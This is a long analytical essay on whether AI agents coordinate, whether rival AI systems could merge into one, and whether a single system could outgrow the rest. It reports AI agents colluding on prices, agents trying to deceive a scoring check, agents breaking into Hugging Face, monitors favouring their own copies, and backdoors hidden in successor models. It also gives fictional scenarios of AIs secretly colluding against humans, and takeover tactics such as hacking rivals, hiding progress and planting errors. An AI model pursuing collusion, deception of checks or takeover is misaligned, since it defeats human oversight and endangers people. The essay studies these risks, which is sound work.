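In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether copies of one model cooperate with each other. Each group of copies played a game in which an agent could give some of its resources to another, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Everyone does best if everyone gives, but each agent saves resources by giving nothing. The more successful half of each group survived into the next generation, and the newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies.

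Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and grew much richer, while groups of GPT-4o did not learn to cooperate. The GPT-4o agents had identical weights, just as the Claude agents did, so identical weights were not enough to make them cooperate. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

Agents can also act together when their goals conflict. In another experiment from 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models could see past prices but could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Each model's task was to make money for its own firm, so the high prices don't show that the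 models had a shared goal.

A model may also judge itself and its copies too favorably. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other writers when people saw no difference in quality. METR may have encountered this bias in its investigation. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and some of the agents in them were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and its account of one deceptive act did not make clear that the act was malicious. METR found no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out.

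This favouritism doesn't require loyalty, since a model may simply rate familiar reasoning as more convincing, as people do. The effect on oversight is similar either way, because a monitor that shares the habits of the system it watches will tend to accept the same faults.

### How much of Moltbook was prompted by people

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and started to invent a private language. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society of more than two million registered agents with no human users.

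*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of what made Moltbook famous. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed at the time, and that people could post as any agent. To estimate how often people stepped in, Li relied on the agents' timer, which typically woke them every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals.

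Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

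The measure can be wrong in both directions. An agent might post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing. An agent might also look autonomous when its owner told it to found a religion and then left it alone. Li also found no significant link between an agent's timing and signs such as promotional language. Li explains that these signs capture a different kind of human influence, but they still don't confirm the timing measure.

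Better evidence comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. We would expect this if the owners of irregular agents were paying close attention to them.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts linked agents across the whole of Moltbook, but suggested that their interaction might only superficially imitate human behaviour online. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other hardly ever commented in return.

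Some evidence suggests that agents share norms. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. Agents could do this without having a shared goal, because language models learn to continue text in the style of what came before. The nearest thing to single control was human bot farming, which Li identifies in four accounts that produced about 32 per cent of all comments until the platform intervened.

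People built the setting in each of these cases. OpenAI chose the exercises and trained the agents to collaborate, and researchers wrote the rules of the games. Moltbook gave its agents a file of suggestions, and posts that followed the suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. The agents were also early, and several experiments used models that are now two years old. Their failures to coordinate are therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence, but their successes are stronger evidence, since a more capable system could presumably organise itself at least as well as the agents did in July.

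### Failing together without a common purpose

Before they turned to Hugging Face, the July agents spent most of their effort trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned them a pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that OpenAI had set the scoring program to also check how they found their answers. Hundreds of agents worked on the deception for days. Adding more agents did not correct the mistake, because the newcomers could read the same paper, they tended to reason in the same way, and the agents already on the board told them that the check was real.

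Copies are especially likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 machines each break down on one day in a hundred. If the causes are unrelated, about ten break down on a typical day and the other 990 keep working. If the cause is a flaw they all share, they all work for 99 days and then all break down on the same day. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but in the second case no working machine is left to take over.

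This can happen without the machines wanting anything or even being connected to one another. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The computers ran the same software and received the same bad file. A shared flaw could also make thousands of AI agents go wrong in the same hour, though many people would suspect a conspiracy.

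Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would raise the figure even for models with nothing in common. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

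Rival systems could therefore have many of the same blind spots even while their owners competed. This would weaken one of the safeguards of a multipolar world, because a second system can't catch an error that it also makes. The rivals would still be separate agents, because they would share some knowledge and mistakes but not goals or a single controller.

One way to tell whether units share a purpose or only a flaw is to see how the others respond when one fails. Units with a common purpose warn each other, change their plans or take over the lost work, while units that share only a flaw carry on and make the same mistake. The July agents all kept their false belief about the scoring program throughout, but they also warned each other. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment and stopped responding, others were telling the whole board within about ten minutes not to repeat it.

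## How rival systems could merge by agreement

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. Rival companies or governments would probably build systems with different weights and goals, which would have less reason to act together. But these systems might agree to replace themselves with a single system. That would create one network, in the senses of shared goals and single control, without anyone having to win a war.

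### Trade or merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed such mergers on a mailing list about the future of AI. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two ordinary companies that could both gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to haggle over terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. A merger removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have interests of their own and somebody has to supervise them.

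Dai thought that two AIs could merge without lasting agency costs. He assumed that each AI has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and that it chooses whatever gives the highest expected number. The two would build a third AI whose utility function was a weighted average of theirs, then hand over all their information and assets to it. Suppose one AI wants to build telescopes and the other wants to restore forests. If they trade, the forest AI might exaggerate how much it values a mountain top to get a better price. The merged AI would want both telescopes and forests, so it could decide how to use the mountain top without bargaining or enforcing a contract.

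Human firms can't merge this way, because nobody can build a chief executive from scratch whose only aim is the agreed one. When two car makers merge, the same managers stay on with the same ambitions. The two AIs would have to check their successor only once, while they were building it. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running, since an existing AI could presumably show inspectors one program and run another.

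He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge this way might each rewrite their goals to match a common utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they had all done so. Dai noted that this second process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to supervise the last agreement.

### A bargain between two rivals

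Suppose A and B are about to fight over all the world's resources. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the fighting would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. Each values resources by their square root, so four times as much is only twice as good. A's expected utility from fighting is 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.54, and B's is 0.4 × √0.8, or about 0.36.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
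|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Merge, with 60% of resources used for A's goals and 40% for B's | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Merge, 80% and 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Merge, 30% and 70% | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Both sides do better under any of these mergers than in a war. They avoid the destruction and also the gamble, which matters to a side that values the first half of the resources more than the second. A gains if its share is above 29 per cent, and B gains if A's share is below 87 per cent.

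If they settle on 60/40, they need to find the weights that will make their successor choose that division. Let *w* be the weight on A's utility and *x* the share of resources used for A's goals. The successor maximises

*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(1 − *x*)

It moves resources towards A's goals until the gain in one term from moving a little more would equal the loss in the other. This happens when *w*/(1 − *w*) = √(*x*/(1 − *x*)). For *x* = 0.6, the right-hand side is about 1.22, so *w* is about 0.55.

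The weighted sum comes from a theorem about ethics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how an impartial planner should combine the preferences of many people. Mongin's (1994) version of the theorem assumes that everyone, including the planner, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

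A planner who multiplied utilities instead of adding them would break the second assumption. Suppose one coin toss gives either A or B a utility of 1 and the other person 0, while a second toss gives both 1 or both 0. A and B each expect 0.5 from either toss, so both are indifferent. The sum of their utilities averages 1 in both tosses, but the product is always 0 in the first and averages 0.5 in the second, so this planner would prefer the second.

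The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The weights also mean nothing until the parties agree on a scale for utility, because doubling all of A's utility numbers would leave A's preferences unchanged but double A's influence on the sum. In the example, both scales run from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

A weighted sum works badly when utilities are linear, meaning that every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. With a weight of 0.55 on A, each unit adds more to the sum if it goes to A, so the successor gives A everything. B would refuse to merge, because it would get nothing, whereas fighting would give it 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The parties could instead require the successor to divide resources 60/40 regardless of the weighted sum, or hold a lottery that gives A's goals a 60 per cent chance of getting everything. Either way, A expects 0.6 and B expects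 0.4, which is more than either would expect from fighting.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a conflict between two AIs that only a lottery can resolve. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and each succeeds only if its product takes up at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe, so both would fail if they split it evenly. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would never agree to the merger. Both might accept a coin toss, but standard decision theory doesn't let a single agent prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to each of those outcomes. Dai inferred that rational AIs might have to merge into something that is not rational by the usual definition.

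A simpler answer is to toss the coin first and then build a successor with the winner's goal. But the loser would then rather fight than build that successor, so before the toss both systems would have to give up their assets to a mechanism that neither controlled.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

In Dai's second case, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90 per cent sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could buy something worth 2 elsewhere. If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from doing so. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from trying either one and would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

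Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how a shared system should act when its owners hold different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour to an even split.

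No robot with fixed weights can offer both of them 27. Critch and Russell proved that if a deal can't be improved for one party without hurting another, the system must follow two rules. It judges how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, and Alice gets the cake. If both parties hold the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct.

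Small differences in belief could have large effects over time. Suppose A gave a 60 per cent chance to each of 20 unrelated events, B gave each a 50 per cent chance, and all 20 happened. A's weight would grow to about 38 times B's (1.2²⁰). The merged system would then work almost entirely for A, under terms that B had accepted because it expected to be the better forecaster. Critch and Russell note that such deals need parties who will honour them once the bets are settled. A complete merger would partly solve this, because the loser would have no assets left to withdraw.

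Superintelligent rivals could resolve many of their disagreements by sharing evidence. The hardest to resolve would be over who would win a war. In the square-root example, if each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will refuse any share below 51 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. They could settle this by comparing weapons, but a secret weapon may stop working once the enemy knows about it.

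Even rivals that agree on the odds may fail to reach a deal. Any share for A between 29 and 87 per cent leaves both sides better off than fighting, so each has a reason to hold out for more. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, which here gives A about 59 per cent, but A might prefer a different rule. Because the shares depend on who would win a fight, each side also has a reason to build weapons before the talks. Intelligence helps negotiators find good deals, but it doesn't settle which of them should give way. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail even between superintelligent agents that faithfully serve their developers.

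### What a merger adds to peace

A and B could also draw a border and keep 60 and 40 per cent of the resources instead of merging. Their utilities would be the same 0.77 and 0.63. So merging benefits them only if one system can do more with the resources than two systems at peace. For example, a merged system might not have to guard the border or do the same research twice.

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the savings would be very large. Big companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size this cancels the benefit. Dai blamed most of the coordination cost on differences in values, which lead people to hide information and employers to pay for monitoring. These costs would mostly disappear in a company where every worker was an AGI loyal to the chief executive,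 as in the firms of copies that Patel imagines. Unlike the 2008 proposal, this one doesn't require anyone to have a utility function.

Monopolies in different industries would also gain by merging. Suppose a battery costs $4,000 to make and its only maker charges $9,000. A car maker with $20,000 of other costs can't sell a car for less than $29,000 without losing money, so a customer willing to pay $27,000 goes without. If one company made both, the car would cost it $24,000 to make, and it could sell to that customer at a profit. Dai saw no efficiency reason for mergers to stop before copies of one AGI ran the whole economy. He thought it plausible that some countries would put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete those that didn't.

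Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found much of this persuasive but questioned several steps in an exchange with Dai. From his experience of large companies, he thought the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for anyone to understand, more than differences in people's aims. He also argued that copies with identical values would still have to tell one another what they knew. Dai replied that a merged company could let its divisions run almost independently and step in only in the rare cases where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, while Dai admitted some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. The teams of agents that Cemri and colleagues studied coordinated badly even though their values matched.

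They also disagreed about whether competition would force countries to centralise. Shah pointed out that a company that falls behind goes bankrupt, but a country with a less efficient economy carries on. Dai answered that such a country would lose influence until its opinions hardly mattered. Both thought that military rivalry would add to the pressure to centralise. Dai also noted that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, partly on theoretical grounds, and he called this a cautionary tale about predictions like his own.

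In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to be organised differently, as a large collection of services that each perform a task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a superintelligent translator that captures subtleties even a native speaker would miss. Such a program could be better than any human at its job without having goals for the wider world, and would then have none to merge with another system's. Developing new services would be a service too, so the collection could keep improving without containing an agent that redesigned itself. Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function.

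Dai answered that services built for different tasks would have conflicts of interest, so a unified agent with the same resources would improve faster. Shah thought this was a fair reply to one of Drexler's arguments, but he thought the main argument for services was that they are easier to build. Events since 2019 partly support each side. A single general model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, so the technology is less divided than Drexler's account suggests. But people mostly use these models for limited tasks, much as he expected, and a model that can do many kinds of task need not have broad goals.

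Drexler also holds that collusion between AI systems is easy to disrupt under the right conditions. The July agents colluded readily, but nearly all shared the same weights, and they had a message board to plan on. Collusion would presumably be harder for systems that differed more and had no such board.

### Checking what the successor wants

Dai's proposal depends on the two AIs being able to check their successor. A trained network's goals, so far as it has any, are spread through billions of weights, and nobody can yet read them out reliably. They aren't written on one line of a program, as it was natural to imagine in 2008.

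This makes it hard to write down the weighted sum. A and B can't average their model weights if they have different designs, and they may not know their own utility functions. They could score a large number of possible futures and train the successor on the combined scores, but then each would gain by lying. In the square-root example, B might claim that any share below half was worthless to it. If A believed this and still wanted a deal, B would get half instead of 40 per cent.

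Either party might also try to sabotage the successor. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no practical amount of testing will reveal. The backdoor could make the successor obey A whenever its input contained a secret phrase. To prevent this, each party could repeat the training on its own machines, using data and random numbers that both had chosen, and check that the resulting weights matched exactly. That would stop either side from secretly altering the weights, but it wouldn't show that the agreed training produced the agreed goals. Developers already have this problem with their own systems, and a hostile co-designer would make it worse.

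Two superintelligences might solve these problems, but better checking would also help them stay separate. If A and B could prove what a new AI would do, each could replace itself with a version that kept its old goals and reliably obeyed a peace treaty. Merging was attractive because it avoided the work of enforcing agreements. These replacements would avoid most of that work too, and neither side would have to trust a single successor with everything. Dai's argument is therefore strongest if AIs can check a jointly built successor but not each other.

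### Cheating before the handover

AI 2027, a work of fiction published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, describes such a merger. In the story, American and Chinese superintelligences have helped push their countries into an arms race. In 2029 the two AIs propose to end it by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, which will replace them both and is supposed to want both nations to flourish. People accept the plan, and international monitors watch the replacement. But the real compromise is between the two AIs, neither of which shares human values. Consensus-1 inherits their goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

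The scenario describes a plausible way the parties might prevent cheating. They replace their machines in stages, so that neither is defenceless while the other is fully armed. Suppose each side starts with 100 equal units of computing power and has replaced 30 of them. If one side then breaks the deal, it has 70 units left and must fight its own 30 replacements as well as all 100 of its opponent's units. After each side has replaced 60, a cheater would have 40 units against 160. Cheating is therefore most tempting at the start, when the sides are even, and becomes less attractive with every stage.

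This calculation assumes that each side knows how many machines the other has. A party that had hidden a third of its data centres could convert the rest and keep the hidden ones under its own control. In the scenario, a successor running most of a country's machines would search for the hidden ones. It might well find a data centre that used as much electricity as a city, but it would have more trouble finding a copy of the old AI's weights, which would fit in a drawer. That copy could do little until somebody gave it computers to run on.

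AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional follow-up, gives more detail about hardware. Three AIs agree to divide outer space 50/25/25 and design a new system to enforce the deal. The system needs chips that can run nothing else, and factories take most of a year to make enough of them. For the first few months, the countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Then they fit data centres with devices that let inspectors confirm nobody is training AI there, and gradually switch the centres back on. Even at the end, the three AIs are not certain that the new system has the goals they tried to give it.

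The bargain in this story also fits the earlier example. The two AIs hostile to people get more than their strength would justify, because the third represents people and therefore dreads a war. All three survive with their own goals and give up control only over the matters the treaty covers, so the outcome resembles a federation more than a single mind.

### Owners and laws

AI systems don't legally own anything, so a merger would need the consent of the companies or governments that own them, unless the systems acted without it. Competition law would be another obstacle. Shah pointed out that monopolies often want to merge already and that the law stops them. Dai replied that American law forbids mergers that reduce competition, but that two monopolies in different industries may not be competing. Shah guessed that courts would apply the spirit of the law but said he would want to ask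 a lawyer. A government merging its own systems with another country's could change the law.

The more firmly people can control their AI systems, the less able those systems are to merge on their own initiative. Many developers want AI systems that their owners can correct or shut down. But if the owners of system A can change its goals whenever they like, A can't make a lasting promise to system B. Each system would therefore want a merged successor that the other's owners couldn't alter.

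The owners might still choose to merge their systems themselves. Critch and Russell hoped that two nations would share one powerful AI instead of racing to build two, since a race leaves each with less time to make its system safe. Such an agreement would need the same safeguards as one between machines, and the people signing it would have to be able to check the successor's goals themselves, rather than rely on the AIs being replaced, as the signatories do in AI 2027.

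## How one system could outgrow all the others

Rivals have a reason to bargain only while each can hurt the other. A system that got far enough ahead would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It could take sole control of the world without anyone's consent, even if its rivals had different knowledge and opposing goals.

### From self-improvement to control

Bostrom's argument builds on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and has five steps:

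1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to do most of the work of improving itself.
2. Each improvement helps it to find the next one, so it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.
3. The next-best project is months or years behind, so the leader finishes this climb before anyone else starts.
4. For a while the leader has no equal, and it can stop the others from catching up.
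5. It does so, and becomes a singleton.

The third step depends on how long the climb takes. Bostrom thought that a climb of days or weeks would probably have one winner, that one of decades would probably have several, and that one of months or a few years could have either outcome.

The last step requires a leader willing to use its advantage. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and did not use them to conquer anyone. Participants in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a ruthless attack on Soviet cities would have been enough. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third argued that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances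 of ruling the world and being destroyed, but that an AI with less fear of losing might accept it.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If two systems improve at the same steady rate, and one started earlier, the leader's advantage is

2^(*L*/*T*)

where *L* is the lead and *T* is the time in which capability doubles. A leader that is three doublings ahead is 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, times as capable. The table shows what a three-month lead is worth.

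| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1 | 2 times |
| Month | 3 | 8 times |
| Week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

So a lead that hardly matters when progress is slow could be overwhelming when it is fast. With a doubling every hour, a one-day lead would mean a factor of nearly 17 million.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical analogies to argue that one project could win control even if AI improved without any sudden jump. Faster progress could make a lead more valuable: if everyone progressed ten times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before. But faster progress may also shorten leads, because followers can copy faster too. If leads became ten times shorter, the leader would gain no extra advantage.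 Kokotajlo later said that his argument contained a big mistake.

### Whether the gap grows or closes

The formula assumes that a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms, which keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. The real relationship could be weaker or stronger. A simple model is

rate of improvement = *k* × *C*^*p*

where *C* is capability, *k* is a constant and *p* measures the returns to self-improvement. If *p* is below 1, returns diminish and the follower gradually closes the ratio. If *p* is above 1, the leader pulls further and further away.

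Suppose both systems start at a capability of 1 and improve at an initial rate of 1 a year, but the leader starts three months earlier.

| Effect of doubling capability | Advantage when the follower starts | Six months later | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement 1.4 times faster (*p* = ½) | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Improvement twice as fast (*p* = 1) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Improvement four times faster (*p* = 2) | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |

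One month after the last column, the equation in the bottom row gives the leader infinite capability. Nothing real becomes infinite, so by then some limit the equation leaves out, such as electricity or the speed of experiments, must have slowed the leader's growth. Whether the leader wins depends on how far ahead it is when that happens.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that the bottom row describes the world. Millidge (2025) said in a keynote talk that most real-world returns seem to diminish, which makes runaway self-improvement unlikely. Language models provide some evidence for this. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it, so halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small fall in error can bring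 a large gain in useful ability, and a cleverer system might find a better training method.

In January 2026 Millidge listed conditions for one system to win, including that it must improve itself quickly compared with the length of its lead. Developers currently take about three to six months to train a new model. If each generation takes six months, a project three months ahead can't complete an extra one before its rival reaches the point where it was. More chips and power stations would help, but they take months or years to build. An AI could avoid some of this delay by learning continuously, without retraining from scratch, or by rewriting the ordinary software around its neural network, which takes minutes. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go.

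### The 2008 debate

Much of this disagreement goes back to a long exchange between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's ability.) Yudkowsky, who was already arguing that a superintelligence could kill everyone, thought that a single AI might go from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks. Hanson thought that even a very fast change would involve much of the world economy at once.

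Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this might work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating any industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

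He then listed some of the main factors that determine how far ahead of the others the best competitor finishes.

| A larger margin for the winner | A smaller margin for the winner |
|---|---|
| Rivals have very unequal resources | Rivals learn from one another's leaks |
| Winning one round helps with the next | Rivals share standards and designs |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Rivals buy supplies from one another |
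| The first to take a resource can defend it cheaply | Each rival can survive in its own niche |

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added *recursivity*, meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He answered the Engelbart example with this point, arguing that a better mouse does not change its user's brain, while an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer.

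Yudkowsky also argued that a week only sounds short to a human. A 2 GHz processor goes through about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in that time, which he suggested might be enough. Today's models would get through far fewer steps of thought. At 67 tokens a second, the ceiling calculated earlier for a model that fills its chips, a model could produce about 40 million tokens in sequence in a week. That is still several hundred books' worth of thinking, and thousands of copies could work in parallel.

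*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual transition, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. But he guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to month, and at those speeds a three-month lead would make one competitor between 8 and 8,000 times larger than another. Hanson's future can therefore avoid a single winner only if ideas and goods spread so easily that nobody gets three months ahead.

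Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, uses history as evidence that the gains would spread. He points to three occasions when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were more widely shared each time, and he thinks all three transitions came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Our ancestors left no rival human species alive, whereas British industry had imitators across Europe and America within decades. Three cases are very few, and Hanson himself calls this evidence weak. Yudkowsky considered it the wrong comparison, because the human brain stayed much the same in all the economic cases.

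Hanson (2019) notes in *How lumpy AI services?* that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists then to merge into a few giant firms. They were wrong about most industries, although some software markets have come close.

Their dispute stemmed from different views of what intelligence consists of. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks it depends on having many tools, each with a fairly specific use. If so, progress comes in many small steps, which are easy to copy one at a time. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into design to matter more. Hanson replied that even 20 insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough for one small team to overtake the world.

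Both men were partly wrong about what followed. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, but language models overtook it with a fairly simple design, a great deal of text and more computing power. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little complexity this took. But the models were built by companies that spent billions of dollars and had several competitors, not by a small team with a secret insight, and outsiders could watch them improve in steps. Yudkowsky now also thinks that scaling up a system could make it very capable without recursive self-improvement. In that case money and chips, which are harder to hide than an insight, matter more than he expected in 2008.

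### Why capability is not yet power

A system that designs chips eight times as well as its rival doesn't automatically have eight times as many chips, let alone eight times as many soldiers. In the 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would produce a trillion dollars of output a year, less than the world's military spending at the time. At 10,000 times, it would produce about an eighth of world output. The biggest AI companies now spend tens of billions, so they would need a smaller, but still very large, increase in productivity to reach the same output.

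Another participant replied that a leader could control the world without producing half of its output. It might be enough to take over the main armies, or to steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had grown too powerful. He did see one way for a small company to jump ahead. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent of what mattered. This would work best if nobody else expected the change.

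The participants also argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. One objected that the Spanish won in large part because of the diseases they accidentally brought with them. Another pointed out that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which took its advice. This seems right, so counting only a system's own robots could badly underestimate its power. But the Spanish also had several decades to consolidate their conquests, with no comparable rival a few months behind them.

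A leader in a close race would have to use its intelligence to gain control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks winning elections or cornering markets would usually take too long. Breaking into rivals' computers would be much quicker. The leader could delete their models or, more subtly, plant errors that made each new version slightly worse. It could also spread false research results or try to incapacitate its competitors' staff.

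Whether any of this works depends on the balance between attack and defence. An attacker needs only one way in, but a defender can disconnect its machines, keep copies of its weights offline and use its own nearly equal AI to look for weaknesses. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already break into another company's systems, although it ended within days. Millidge suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at such attacks, so he counts computer security among the most important conditions.

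### Coalitions against the leader

The strongest system could still be weaker than all the others together. Millidge describes this as the gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. Suppose that there are *n* equally capable rivals and that their strengths simply add up. The leader can overpower them all only if 2^(*L*/*T*) is greater than *n*, or in other words if

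*L* > *T* × log₂ *n*

With five rivals, the lead has to be longer than 2.3 doubling times, so a three-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled every 39 days or faster.

Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets slightly ahead of computer opponents can use the extra land to raise more soldiers, then use them to take more land, until nobody can resist. Human opponents see this coming and gang up on the leader. He says games between humans often settle into two large alliances of nearly equal strength. European states similarly formed one coalition after another against Napoleon's France, which had beaten most of them separately.

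Adding up the members' strengths overstates the coalition's power, however. Each member would prefer the others to do the fighting, and the leader can offer any of them a separate deal. In ancient China, six rival states repeatedly allied against Qin, but their alliances broke up and Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. Timing matters too. If a leader hid its progress until it was a hundred times as capable as any rival, the others would learn of the danger too late to use their combined strength.

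AI rivals might ally against a leading system more effectively than the Chinese kingdoms allied against theirs. They could communicate faster, remember every broken promise and perhaps inspect one another's code, as the previous section described. But the leader could use the same abilities to control its own copies, and it would not have to negotiate with them if they shared its goals.

Millidge concludes from these conditions that several powers are more likely than one, but he holds this view weakly and says that confident predictions here would be foolhardy. His case is strongest for a close race in which progress is public and training is slow. It applies much less to a race in which one side leads by two years.

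### Winning without a decisive moment

A leading AI system might end up with nearly everything even without a sudden breakthrough, because its advantage compounds. Millidge regards this as a serious argument against his own conclusion. A pharaoh had to send out a general who might seize the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself, so it might avoid the coordination costs that Dai blamed for limiting the size of companies.

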